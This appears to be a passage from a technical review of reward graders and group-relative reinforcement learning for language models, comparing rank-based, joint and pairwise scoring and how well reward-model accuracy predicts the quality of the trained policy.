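| Dr. GRPO | 56.2 | 18.9 | 44.3 | 63.4 | 45.7 |
| GRPO | 72.7 | 27.5 | 46.6 | 65.4 | 53.1 |
| DAPO | 74.2 | 26.6 | 46.8 | 66.1 | 53.4 |
| Anchors only, no ranking within intervals | 78.3 | 27.6 | 45.6 | 65.9 | 54.3 |
| Anchors and ranking within intervals | 82.8 | 30.2 | 48.8 | 67.3 | 57.3 |

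The two bottom rows are the most relevant to close pairs. Without ranking inside the intervals, rollouts in the same interval receive the same rank, and the policy does only about one point better than DAPO. Ordering the rollouts that the anchors can't separate adds another three points.

Other comparisons suggest that differences of one or two points aren't reliable. Updating the anchors during training raised the average by 2.3 points when the first anchors came from an existing dataset of ranked answers, but lowered it by 1.2 when they came from the policy's own first rollouts. Starting with two, four or seven anchors from the policy gave averages of 55.7, 55.3 and 57.2. These reversals have no obvious explanation and the tables include no confidence intervals, so they may come from variation between training runs. Even the weakest of these versions, at 55.0, scored above DAPO.

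The anchors' text matters as well as their order. When the grader saw the anchors' labels without their text, the AlpacaEval 2 score fell from 82.8 to 51.9. Placing rollouts in intervals at random is therefore much worse than scoring each rollout separately, even if the grader then carefully orders the rollouts within each interval.

### Removing the division

The result in the Dr. GRPO row appears to contradict an experiment by Li and colleagues in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*. They argue that the division amplifies noise. To test this, they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with and without it, using 10,000 prompts, eight rollouts per prompt and scores from a learned reward model. GPT-4o judged the results.

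| Measure | Untrained | With division | Without division |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, corrected for length | 31.9 | 48.7 | 52.6 |
| Arena-Hard, creative writing | 7.1 | 61.1 | 68.1 |
| Distinct answers to the same prompt | 5.28 | 2.08 | 2.28 |

The reported intervals for the two Arena-Hard results, 57.6 to 65.6 and 64.6 to 70.8, overlap slightly. When the researchers added either of two diversity rewards, removing the division also helped on AlpacaEval, by 5.3 and 3.5 points. On Arena-Hard, it helped by 6.6 points with one reward and made almost no difference with the other (−0.9). Each result comes from a single trained model, but five of these six comparisons favour leaving the division out.

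*RankBuffer* may have found the opposite for two reasons. Dr. GRPO also changes how the loss averages over tokens, whereas the two runs in the table above differ only in the division. The scale of the scores may also matter. A learned reward model's scores have no fixed range and may be far apart for one prompt, but a grader that rates responses on a bounded scale often gives nearly equal scores. Without the division, those small gaps produce small updates, so after 200 steps the policy may just be at an earlier stage of training. Dr. GRPO's results lie between the starting policy's and GRPO's on all four benchmarks, which is consistent with slower learning. A developer who removes the division therefore needs to retune the size of the updates before concluding that the division was useful.

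The two papers do agree about close scores. Under the theory, when a grader's errors are as large as the true differences in a group, a developer can reduce that group's weight or improve its ordering. Removing the division reduces the weight, and ranking rollouts together is an attempt to improve the ordering.

### Scoring a group in one pass

*You Only Judge Once* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward model that scores every response to a prompt in a single pass. The model is built for prompts with images or video, and it reads the prompt followed by all the responses, with a marker between them. GRRM, the grader for translation, also reads a group of responses together, but it writes out a comparison before scoring them.

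The model reads from left to right, so each response's score can depend on the responses before it but not on those after it. The first response is in effect scored on its own, and only the last can be compared with all the others. The researchers shuffled the order of responses during training so that the model wouldn't learn to favour a position.

They compared this design with a version that scores each response separately, using the same base model and the same subset of the training data. Part of the test used sets of four responses that people had ranked. The table shows how often each version picked the response people ranked first, which would happen 25% of the time by guessing.

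| Base model | Scoring | Images | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo2-4B | together | 52.5% | 47.1% |
| Molmo2-4B | separately | 41.2% | 37.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | together | 58.8% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | separately | 49.6% | 40.6% |

When the test had only two responses, scoring them separately with Qwen3-VL-4B worked better than scoring them together on three of four benchmarks. The advantage of scoring together may therefore depend on the number of responses. It could also come from the training objective, because the joint version learned to pick the best of a whole set and the separate version learned from pairs.

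Yang and colleagues then used both kinds of reward model to train Molmo2-4B with GRPO, on 50,000 open-ended prompts with four rollouts each.

| Reward | WildVision | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 54.6 | 92.4 | 3.98 |
| Separate scores | 55.8 | 91.6 | 4.17 |
| Joint scores | 60.2 | 97.0 | 4.25 |

The validation reward rose steadily with joint scores and stayed roughly flat with separate ones. The researchers attribute the difference to direct comparison between responses. They reported the best of several configurations for the separate version, which makes the comparison fairer, but the separate scorer was a weak reward model. In the test on a subset of the data, it averaged 54.0% over six benchmarks, while Skywork-VL-Reward, an existing model that also scores responses separately, averaged 63.0%. A run with a stronger separate scorer would show whether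 joint scoring itself matters or only the reward model's accuracy.

### What comparison costs

For a group of $G$ rollouts, scoring each response separately takes $G$ grader calls and comparing every pair takes $G(G-1)/2$. For a group of 10, that is 10 and 45 calls, respectively. But the number of calls is a poor measure of compute, because a call that contains several responses takes longer to process.

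The table is based on a prompt and rubric totaling 1,000 tokens and responses of 500 tokens each, and it excludes the grader's output. With four anchors, the number of calls depends on how many intervals contain more than one rollout.

| Method for a group of 10 | Calls | Tokens the grader reads |
|---|---|---|
| Score each rollout separately | 10 | 15,000 |
| Compare every pair | 45 | 90,000 |
| Place among four anchors, then rank within intervals | 11 to 15 | 39,000 to 45,000 |
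| Read all ten together | 1 | 6,000 |

Anchors cut the number of calls to nearly that of separate scoring, but they only halve the reading compared with all pairs, because the grader rereads the anchors for every rollout. In a group of four, comparing all six pairs would take 12,000 tokens, while placing the rollouts among four anchors would take 14,000. Anchors save tokens in larger groups, because the tokens they need grow in proportion to the group's size, while those for all pairs grow with its square.

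The training in *RankBuffer* produced 32,000 rollouts in 4,000 groups of eight and used about 36,900 grader calls, or 1.15 per rollout. Comparing every pair within each group would have taken 112,000 calls. The method also used less than half the tokens of the most accurate competing method, which ranks rollouts by pairwise wins and reached almost the same benchmark scores.

Running the calls in parallel hides some of the cost. Wang and colleagues timed the reward calculation for four groups per training step on four dedicated graphics processors. With eight images per group, separate scoring took 3 seconds and comparing all pairs took 7. With 16 images, the times were 5 and 22 seconds. The number of calls rose 7.5 times in the larger groups and the time 4.4 times. (The paper gives 3.1, which is the growth in pairwise time from groups of eight to groups of 16.)

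Joint reading saves tokens because the grader reads the prompt only once. If the prompt takes $P$ tokens and each response takes $R$, separate scoring takes

$$\frac{G(P+R)}{P+GR}$$

times as many tokens as joint reading. The ratio is close to $G$ when the prompt is much longer than the responses. That explains why Yang and colleagues measured a speed-up of 3.9 times for four responses to a question about a video, but only about 2 times for images. With long answers to short questions, the ratio moves towards 1. A developer grading medical advice would save less than one grading short answers about a long document. Yang and colleagues also tested accuracy only up to four responses, so the table's cheapest row comes with the least evidence that the order stays accurate.

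A developer could also use the extra tokens for separate scoring. Comparing all pairs in the group of 10 takes 90,000 tokens, which is enough to score every response six times. If the errors are independent, six readings reduce noise of 0.05 to 0.02, and the chance of correctly ordering a pair with a quality gap of 0.02 rises from 0.61 to 0.76. Comparisons justify the extra tokens only if they do better than repeated scoring. They may well do so, because a grader's errors often recur when it rereads a response, but none of the baselines above used the extra tokens.

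### When the size of a difference matters

Methods that use only the order of scores assume that the distances between them are mostly noise. If the distances carry information, discarding them can produce a worse policy even when the grader makes no mistakes.

Suppose a policy can answer a medical question in two ways. A cautious answer always has a quality of 0.7. A confident answer has a quality of 0.8 60% of the time, but the other 40% of the time it makes a dangerous omission and has a quality of 0.1, so its average is 0.52. The policy can't tell in advance how a confident answer will turn out. Assume that the grader measures quality exactly, each group has eight rollouts, tied responses share credit equally, and the policy changes only how often it gives each kind of answer.

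| Advantage | Share of confident answers at the end of training | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| Score minus the group's mean | 0% | 0.70 |
| Standardised score | about 19% | 0.67 |
| Rank or win rate | 100% | 0.52 |

A confident answer beats a cautious one 60% of the time, so rewards based on ranks or win rates reinforce confident answers on average, whatever the mix of answers in the group. The policy ends up giving only confident answers, and their average quality is more than a quarter lower than that of the original mix.

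Standard GRPO has a milder form of the problem. If one answer in a group of eight is confident and the rest are cautious, dividing by the standard deviation gives the confident answer +2.65 for a win and −2.65 for a loss, even though the loss is six times as large. The large losses count for more than the small wins only when several answers are confident. The two effects balance when about one answer in five is confident. Subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation always favours the cautious answer.

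This example illustrates a result Gao and colleagues proved. When rewards depend on the rest of the group, as win rates and joint scores do, GRPO trains the policy to beat its own other answers, which isn't always the same as giving good answers on average.

The same problem can affect evaluation. Choi and colleagues measured how often GPT-5 preferred GOPO's answers to GRPO's. The worse policy in the example would beat the better one in 60% of such comparisons. Nothing suggests that this problem explains GOPO's gains on summaries and chat, and a bad summary seldom does as much harm as bad medical advice. But a win rate slightly above 0.5 can't rule it out, and a developer who trains on ranks needs a separate count of serious failures.

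### How far the judges support the results

Another model judged success in most of these experiments, so a policy could score higher by matching that model's preferences. The risk depends on how closely the judge resembles the grader used in training.

| Study | Grader during training | Main judge of the trained policy | Checks that don't use a language model as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | learned reward models | GPT-5 | a program that checks instructions |
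| Wang and colleagues | a pairwise image reward model | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GenEval, T2I-CompBench |
| Li and colleagues | a learned reward model | GPT-4o | diversity measures only |
| *RankBuffer* | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | the same model | none among the four benchmarks |

*RankBuffer* provides the weakest evidence in this respect. All the methods in that study trained on the same model's judgments, so the comparison shows which method gets the most reward from that model, but not whether a higher reward reflects better answers. People, or at least an unrelated model, could check the results by judging answers from the existing policies.

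The test scored by a program avoids this problem. Choi and colleagues trained one policy to follow instructions and evaluated it on IFEval, where code checks whether responses meet constraints such as a word limit or a ban on commas. At every sampling temperature, the best GOPO checkpoint scored higher than the best GRPO checkpoint and came earlier in training. Choosing the best checkpoints by their test scores inflates both methods' results but gives neither an obvious advantage. Meeting such constraints is only a small part of what makes an answer good.

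Wang and colleagues compared their judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with five annotators who decided whether each of 400 images met one stated requirement. The judge matched the majority on 83% of the images, with a kappa of 0.66, while the annotators agreed with one another 92% of the time. The judge is therefore useful but makes mistakes that people would not, and the comparison doesn't show whether it makes more of them on images from a policy trained on a reward model. The gains on GenEval and T2I-CompBench are better evidence that the images improved, although they are smaller, at 3.3 and 1.7 points over training on separate scores.

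Yang and colleagues also tested both policies on 24 standard benchmarks with multiple-choice or short answers. The policy trained on joint scores kept its performance, while the one trained on separate scores got worse on several. This makes it less likely that joint scoring improved the open-ended results by sacrificing accuracy.

None of these training experiments had experts rank the rollouts that the policy learned from. They show that changing how responses are compared can change the policy's score, sometimes by several points, but not whether the new ranking is closer to an expert's. Yang and colleagues came closest to testing this. They measured each reward model against human rankings of four responses before using it in training, and the one that ranked better also trained the better policy. But they compared only two reward models, and the ranked responses came from systems other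 than the policy being trained.

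## Does ranking accuracy predict the trained model?

Two reward models are too few to show whether the one that ranks better generally trains the better policy. Three studies have tested this with 6 to 17 reward models. The researchers measured each model's ranking accuracy, trained policies with it, and compared its accuracy with how well the policies performed. Ranking accuracy here means the share of test items on which a reward model scores the better response above the alternatives. All three studies used learned reward models, which give each response one continuous score, rather than rubric graders.

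### Selecting a response and training a policy

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. On most prompts, a reward model has to score one correct response above three faulty ones, so guessing is right 25% of the time. The researchers also checked whether scores on the benchmark predict how useful a reward model is in two applications.

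In best-of-N selection, a language model writes several responses and a reward model picks the one it scores highest. The researchers had Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open 8-billion-parameter model, write 16 responses to each prompt from seven public tests, then had 113 reward models choose among them. A reward model's benchmark score predicted the quality of its chosen responses well, with a Pearson correlation of 0.87.

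The other application is training Tulu 3 8B SFT, which was done with proximal policy optimization (PPO) using each of 17 reward models. Each trained policy's results were averaged over nine public tests. The starting policy scored 54.1. The two result columns below cover different sets of tests, so figures are comparable only within a column.

| Reward models | Benchmark score | Best-of-16 result | Training result |
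|---|---|---|---|
| 9 from the policy's own model family, trained on similar prompts | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| 3 of the same kind with poor accuracy | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| 2 from the same family, trained on other prompts | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| 3 built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

The nine reward models in the top row differ by up to 19 points in benchmark score, but the policies trained with them finished within 1.2 points of one another. The three Llama-based reward models had the highest benchmark scores and made the best selections, yet they improved the policy by at most 2.3 points. Across the 14 reward models that scored 49.8 or more, the rank correlation between benchmark score and training result is −0.72.

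Malik and colleagues conclude that a reward model should come from the same lineage as the policy. The lineages they compared were fairly close, since Tulu 3 and Llama 3.1 Instruct share a base model and differ only in later training. The gap remained when the researchers weakened the penalty that keeps the policy near its starting point. In a separate test, reward models ranked text from their own family slightly higher than other reward models did. A Llama-based reward model may therefore push a Tulu policy towards Llama's style without improving its answers, but the researchers didn't test this explanation.

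A grader needs different properties for selection and for training. Selection depends only on which response in a group scores highest, so the order of the other 15 responses and the distances between scores have no effect. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a reward model with perfect accuracy is always optimal for best-of-N selection. In training, every score in the group affects the update, and in standard GRPO the spacing between scores matters as well as their order.

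Selection also leaves the language model unchanged. Suppose a grader overrates a flaw that appears in 1% of a model's responses. Best-of-16 can pick a flawed response at most 15% of the time, because the other groups of 16 responses contain none. Training can reinforce the flaw over repeated rounds until most responses have it.

The 0.87 correlation also comes from groups that were fairly easy to rank. The researchers tried generating the 16 responses with stronger language models, but too many of the responses were correct to tell reward models apart, so they chose a weaker model to get responses that varied in quality.

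### When accurate scores are too close together

Razin and colleagues explain how a reward model can rank responses correctly and still train a policy slowly. They define reward variance as the variance of the reward model's scores over the responses the policy would write to a prompt. It is low when the reward model gives the policy's likely responses nearly the same score.

Their main theorem gives a minimum time for the policy's average reward to rise by a fixed amount. This minimum is proportional to

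$$V^{-1/3}$$

where $V$ is the reward variance at the start of training, averaged over the training prompts. If $V$ falls by a factor of 1,000, the minimum time grows tenfold. The result holds for any measure of reward, including true quality, because the theorem limits how fast the policy can change at all. Nearly equal scores produce small updates, and the researchers prove that the updates can't quickly become large later.

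A second theorem shows that, for any starting policy, some reward model orders every pair of responses correctly but makes learning arbitrarily slow, because it gives nearly equal scores to all the responses the policy is likely to write. Another reward model orders almost every pair wrongly but makes learning fast, because it gives one good response a much higher score than the rest. The theorem doesn't show how common such reward models are, and it assumes a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for every possible response.

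#### Tests with controlled reward models

To test the theory, the researchers trained five reward models for a 2.8-billion-parameter policy, Pythia-2.8B. The models differed in how many of their training pairs came from the policy and how many from UltraFeedback, an existing dataset of responses by other models. Instead of paying for human judgments, the researchers treated the scores of another reward model, ArmoRM, as the true quality. They made a sixth reward model by compressing ArmoRM's scores into a narrower range without changing their order.

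| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on dataset responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 0.660 | 0.630 |
| 75% | 0.616 | 0.656 | 0.732 |
| 50% | 0.555 | 0.640 | 0.758 |
| 25% | 0.438 | 0.616 | 0.754 |
| 0% | 0.314 | 0.587 | 0.762 |
| ArmoRM with squeezed scores | 0.111 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

They trained a policy with each, using RLOO, an algorithm that subtracts the average score of the other responses in the group from each response's score. After one pass through the prompts, the gain in true quality had a Pearson correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses, and −0.51 with accuracy on dataset responses. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94.

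The negative correlations come largely from the squeezed reward model, which has perfect accuracy and the lowest variance by design. Reward variance and accuracy on the policy's own responses rank the other five reward models in exactly the same order, so the experiment can't show which of the two led to better policies. The rank correlations that Razin and colleagues report are enough to work out how the six policies ranked after that first pass. Among the five ordinary reward models, the gain in true quality has a rank correlation of 0.6 with both variance and accuracy on the policy's own responses, but −0.3 with accuracy on dataset responses. Five reward models are very few, but the difference suggests that it matters which responses are used to measure accuracy. The reward model trained only on dataset responses was the most accurate of the five on those responses and the least accurate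 on the policy's own, and its policy gained the least.

For the first few training passes, some of the five imperfect reward models produced better policies than ArmoRM's scores did, even though the experiment used those scores as its measure of true quality. With longer training, the gains from the imperfect models levelled off sooner and could reverse. Razin and colleagues therefore still consider accuracy desirable, because it usually makes a policy less likely to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

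High variance isn't enough either. In another experiment, the researchers trained several policies with four public reward models, and the best reward model differed from policy to policy. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest gains in its own score, but it was inaccurate, and true quality didn't rise to match.

#### What changes in standard GRPO

The slow learning in the theorem depends on update size, which standard GRPO evens out between groups. In the theory section's two example groups, RLOO would give the best response an advantage of 0.04 in the close group and 0.4 in the spread one, while standard GRPO gives it 1.34 in both.

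With a noisy, low-variance grader, a model would therefore tend to learn slowly under RLOO or Dr. GRPO, but learn from noise under standard GRPO. Razin and colleagues also ran GRPO in the experiment with public reward models, but those models differ in accuracy as well as variance, so the runs don't isolate the effect of dividing by the standard deviation.

### Errors that don't harm training

Ranking accuracy gives every wrongly ordered pair the same weight. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that some of these errors are harmless and a few even help.

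Their argument starts from how quickly training reinforces a response. In their simplified model, that rate is the response's probability multiplied by the difference between its score and the policy's average score. Training can therefore reinforce a common response that is slightly above average faster than a rare one that is far above average.

Suppose a policy has five possible answers to the fever question. It gives a serviceable answer, with a true score of 0.8, half the time, and an excellent answer, with a score of 1, 5% of the time. The other three answers are bad, each with a score of −1, and share the remaining 45%. The average score is 0, so the push is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 on the serviceable answer and 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 on the excellent one. Because the serviceable answer gains probability quickly, the excellent one becomes rarer at first. Once nearly all the answers are serviceable,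 the average is close to 0.8, both pushes are tiny, and training stalls.

Now suppose a grader wrongly gives the serviceable answer −1. The average falls to −0.9, the push on the excellent answer rises to 0.095, and the pushes on all the other answers become negative. The policy moves straight towards the excellent answer, even though the grader misjudged the policy's most common answer.

Shang and colleagues ran simulations with these numbers and proved that the delay can be arbitrarily long if the excellent answer is rare enough at the start. The table lists their categories.

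| Grader's error | Effect on training |
|---|---|
| Scores a bad response above the best one | harmful, because the policy can learn the bad response |
| Scores a common bad response above the policy's average but below the best response | harmful, because training can stall there |
| Gives a wrong score that is still below the policy's average | usually harmless, unless the response is the best one |
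| Gives a wrong score to a response that the policy almost never writes | negligible |
| Gives a low score to a common, mediocre response | can be beneficial |

The proof about stalling assumes a single prompt, exact calculation over all possible responses, and responses so different that reinforcing one doesn't directly help any other. Real answers to the fever question share much of their content, so reinforcing the serviceable answer would probably also reinforce parts of the excellent one. The researchers show that a mediocre response need not block progress if it is similar enough to the excellent one. A developer also can't rely on a grader to make only helpful errors. A grader that gives low scores to serviceable answers may also give low scores to excellent ones.

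#### Partial credit

The same mechanism may also affect rubric scores, which give partial credit for each criterion met. Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO on prompts that each contained two constraints, such as starting the response with a verb. One reward gave 0.5 for each constraint met, and the other gave 1 for meeting both and 0 otherwise.

When the policy initially met one constraint much more often than the other, partial credit could lead it to learn only the easy one, while the all-or-nothing reward could teach both. When the policy initially met the two about equally often, both rewards tended to work well. But in the setting the researchers highlight, the all-or-nothing reward taught both constraints in about half the runs and neither in the rest, because the policy rarely met both by chance. With some pairs of constraints, partial credit taught both and the all-or-nothing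 reward taught neither.

A program checked the constraints, so the grader made no errors in these runs. Even a perfect ranking of responses can therefore lead to a policy that stops at a partly correct answer.

### Harm-aware accuracy

Shang and colleagues turned part of this theory into a measure that a developer can calculate before training. For a pair of responses, ordinary accuracy requires the worse response to score below the better one. Harm-aware accuracy also accepts the pair if the worse response scores below the policy's average on that prompt:

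$$\mathrm{HAcc} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x}\mathbb{1}\left[r(x,y^-) < \max\{r(x,y^+),\ \bar V(x)\}\right]$$

$n$ is the number of pairs, $y^+$ is the better response to prompt $x$, $y^-$ is the worse one, and $\bar V(x)$ is the average score of ten responses sampled from the policy. The bracket is 1 when the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a reward model gives the policy's responses an average score of 0.6, and it gives the better of two responses 0.4 and the worse one 0.5. Ordinary accuracy counts this as an error, but harm-aware accuracy doesn't, because training would discourage both responses. If the worse response scored 0.7, harm-aware accuracy would also count an error, because training would reinforce that response.

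Harm-aware accuracy has two weaknesses. It counts the pair with scores of 0.4 and 0.5 as correct even if the better response is excellent, in which case training would discourage a response the policy should learn. It also becomes less informative as the policy improves. If the policy's average is higher than the scores of both responses in every test pair, every reward model has a harm-aware accuracy of 1.

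#### The test with 13 reward models

The researchers trained four language models of 1 to 3 billion parameters with each of 13 public reward models, using RLOO with four responses per prompt and about 9,800 prompts from UltraFeedback. They repeated each combination three times and again used ArmoRM's scores as true quality. They measured ranking accuracy on the dataset's response pairs for 500 of the training prompts. Training with GRPO gave similar results.

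The table is based on the results that Shang and colleagues list for each reward model. The middle columns give the Spearman correlation between each measure and the gain in true quality. The last two columns show how much of the largest gain a developer would have lost by training with the reward model that scored highest on that measure.

| Policy | Correlation, accuracy | Correlation, harm-aware | Gain lost, accuracy | Gain lost, harm-aware |
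|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | −0.1 | 0.4 | 18% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.1 | 0.3 | 26% | 0% |
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | −0.2 | −0.2 | 16% | 22% |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.3 | 0.3 | 3% | 3% |

Harm-aware accuracy was the better predictor for both Llama policies and in both cases ranked the best of the 13 reward models first. Using it made little difference to the correlation for the other two policies. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the two measures were almost identical, probably because the untrained policy's responses scored so low that their average seldom exceeded the score of the worse response in a pair. The researchers also tried giving more weight to responses the policy was likely to write, but this didn't help consistently. They report that no correlation reached 0.4 and call reward model evaluation an open problem.

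The relationship is weak partly because the reward models had similar accuracies, from 0.778 to 0.864. With 500 prompts, each figure has a standard error of about 0.017, so the order of neighbouring reward models is partly chance. This is restriction of range again, among graders instead of responses. Accuracy could still predict training results well over a wider range.

Accuracy also didn't show which reward model would make policies worse. The model with the sixth-highest accuracy, internlm2-1_8b-reward, lowered the true quality of two policies, by 1.9 points for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and 1.0 for Qwen3-1.7B-Base. All the other reward models improved both. It was also the worst of the 13 for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct but the best for OLMo-2-1B-SFT. A single accuracy figure can't predict the effect of such a reward model, because it can help one policy and harm another.

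#### Accuracy on other prompts

Accuracy correlated negatively with the gains when the researchers measured it on RewardBench 2 instead of the training prompts, using ArmoRM to determine which responses were better. The reward model with the highest accuracy ranked tenth or lower out of 13 in gains for all four policies. RM-Gemma-2B had the lowest accuracy, but its gains were the second largest for two policies and the third largest for another.

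The reward model that did the most damage, internlm2-1_8b-reward, had the second-lowest accuracy on the benchmark. A developer who used the benchmark to reject the least accurate reward models would have avoided it, but would also have rejected one of the best for three policies.

### Does the order of responses still matter?

The training results in *RewardBench 2* show that a grader's ordering matters despite these correlations, at least when the ordering is bad. Malik and colleagues trained some reward models on flipped preferences, so that they learned to favour worse responses. The reward model with the lowest benchmark score, 6.1%, reduced the policy's average from 54.1 to 38.0. One that scored 21.9% left the average unchanged, and one that scored 42.0% raised it to 56.4. Better reward models from the same family raised it to at least 59.5.

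The results show that accuracy on a general benchmark is a poor basis for choosing a reward model for training. They provide much less evidence about ranking accuracy on the policy's own rollouts. Shang and colleagues' main test used the policy's responses only to set the average for harm-aware accuracy, and took the pairs to be ranked from a dataset. Only Razin and colleagues compared accuracy on both kinds of response in a controlled experiment, and the two measures ranked their five ordinary reward models in nearly opposite orders. The trained model's quality could therefore correlate weakly with accuracy on dataset pairs but strongly with accuracy on rollouts.

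The evidence is also limited because no people rated the trained policies, and models stood in for human judgment. Shang and colleagues repeated their test on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct using a Skywork reward model instead of ArmoRM as the measure of true quality. The five other Skywork reward models then took the top five places, whereas they had come fifth to ninth with ArmoRM. The results varied widely between repeated runs, so the exact places aren't reliable, but the pattern suggests that a reward model can appear to train better policies because it resembles the model used to evaluate them. The overall trends were the same with either measure, and also when a GPT model compared the trained policy's answers with the original's.

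It is also uncertain how far the results apply to rubric graders. A learned reward model rarely gives two responses exactly the same score, whereas rubric scores often tie, as the measurements in rollout groups showed. When Malik and colleagues asked language models to rate four candidate responses from 1 to 10, the models also often gave several of them the same rating. Each tie between responses of different quality lowers both accuracy and variance, so the two are harder to separate for such graders. The policies were also small, with at most 8 billion parameters. The earlier training comparisons of rubric graders covered only two or three graders each, too few to estimate a correlation.

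## How to test a grader's ordering before training

Most of the prediction studies measured accuracy on responses from existing datasets and used another model's judgments in place of human ones. A developer can fill this gap by having experts rank responses from the policy to be trained, then checking whether the grader ranks them the same way.

Published checks partly test whether a grader ranks responses as experts do. *EvoRS* (2026), a paper on reward systems that change as the policy learns, describes a blind audit of groups of rollouts. Three language models rank four responses without seeing the reward scores, and the researchers compare the resulting six pairwise preferences with the order of the rewards. The models agreed with one another on 84% of pairs over 480 groups, but people checked only 20 groups.

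Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, chose a training grader by correlating five candidates' judgments with the majority judgment of three frontier models on 40 responses from the untrained policy. They were right to use the policy's own responses, but they used no experts and didn't test whether the candidates ordered responses to the same prompt correctly. The chosen grader's average correlation was 0.714 and the runner-up's was 0.696, but on rubric verdicts alone the runner-up did better, with 0.735 against 0.719. With 40 responses, differences this small could easily be chance.

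### Collecting the judgments

A fuller test has five steps.

1. Draw prompts at random from the training data.
2. Sample four to eight responses to each prompt from the policy, with the temperature, system prompt and length limit that training will use.
3. Have experts compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, or rank the whole set. Hide the grader's scores, shuffle the order of the responses and allow ties.
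4. Get judgments from at least two experts on each pair, and have each expert judge some pairs again a few days later with the two responses swapped.
5. Score the same responses with the grader three to five times, using the exact prompt and settings planned for training.

If experts can't judge every pair in a group, the developer should choose pairs at random. Pairing the best responses with the worst makes the test easier than the comparisons the grader will face in training.

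Comparing responses probably gives more consistent labels than rating them one at a time. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of experts' aesthetic judgments, the correlation between one annotator's ranking and the group's consensus ranged from 0.78 to 0.92 for comparisons and from 0.71 to 0.87 for single ratings. Among annotators who compared pairs, the share of ties ranged from zero to 25.7%, and those who declared more ties agreed less with the consensus. Experts therefore need a shared rule for ties before they start.

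In *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery*, Okabe, Kishida and colleagues (2026) told their experts to choose a tie only if two items were "genuinely equal". Their seven-point scale, from "clearly A" to "clearly B", also recorded how strongly the expert preferred one item. A developer can use the strength of that preference to measure the quality gap between the items without relying on the grader.

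The data should include each expert's individual judgments. *Whose Gold?* (2026), which compares expert and crowd labels, couldn't use two public datasets because one had a single annotator for each conversation and the other had released only combined scores.

### What to compute

The developer should calculate pairwise accuracy and tau-b for each prompt, then average each over prompts. The developer can calculate the four other measures in the table from the same data.

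| Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Accuracy by quality gap | Pairwise accuracy, separately for pairs that experts call clearly and slightly different |
| Tie rate | Share of all pairs that get equal scores from the grader |
| Flip rate | Share of verdicts that change between two readings, and share of pairs whose order reverses |
| Length error | Correlation between a response's length and the grader's error on it |

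With each group's average score, the developer can also calculate harm-aware accuracy.

Pooling responses from different prompts hides whether a grader can rank responses to the same prompt. With 100 prompts and four responses to each, there are 79,800 pairs of responses, but only 600 of them share a prompt. If quality varies as in the theory section, with a standard deviation of 0.2 between prompts and 0.022 within them, the version of Grader A that gives every response its prompt's true average would have a pairwise accuracy of about 0.96 over all 79,800 pairs, with half credit for ties. But that grader ties all 600 pairs that share a prompt, which are the only pairs GRPO compares.

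To check for the length error, the developer standardises the grader's scores and the experts' scores within each prompt, then subtracts the experts' scores from the grader's. An expert score can be the share of comparisons a response won. The developer then correlates the difference with the response's length relative to the other responses to that prompt. A simpler check compares how often the grader and the experts prefer the longer response. If experts choose it in 55% of pairs and the grader chooses it in 75%, the grader favours length more than the experts do. The comparison with experts matters because longer answers are sometimes better.

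### Grader ties and expert ties

When a grader ties two responses that experts can rank, the tie should count as half correct, which is how Yang and colleagues counted ties in the lawyers' rubric scores. GRPO gives tied responses the same advantage, so on average a tie does about as well as a guess. *EvoRS* ignores reward ties, so under its rule a grader that ties 90% of pairs and orders the rest correctly would have perfect accuracy. That rule is safe only if the tie rate is reported too.

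Pairs that experts rate as equal have no correct order, so the developer should leave them out of pairwise accuracy and check how far apart the grader's standardised scores are on them. If the gaps are as large as those on pairs with a clear winner, GRPO will train on differences that experts don't see.

Tau-b handles tied human scores poorly. Deutsch and colleagues give an example with six translations, four of which people scored the same. One metric ties those four correctly but puts the other two in the wrong order. A second metric orders every untied pair correctly but gives all six translations different scores. Their tau-b values are almost equal, at 0.78 and 0.77, but they get 0.93 and 0.60 on a version of pairwise accuracy that gives credit for correct ties.

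That version has a drawback, because a grader with continuous scores almost never produces an exact tie. Deutsch and colleagues correct for this with tie calibration, which introduces ties into a metric's scores where they improve its result. A developer who calibrates a grader this way needs to apply the same ties in training, or GRPO will still use small score differences that were counted as ties in the test.

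Groups in which every response gets the same score also need a rule, because tau-b is undefined for them. When Deutsch and colleagues rounded one metric's scores into a few wide bands, its average correlation rose substantially because the hard groups became fully tied and dropped out of the average. If only the grader ties a whole group, that group should count as zero. A group that the experts tie completely has no order to recover, so it should be left out for every grader.

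### The expert ceiling

A developer can work out the expert ceiling from how often two experts agree. Suppose each pair has a true order and each expert finds it with probability $p$, independently of the others. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is

$$a = p^2 + (1-p)^2, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad p = \frac{1+\sqrt{2a-1}}{2}$$

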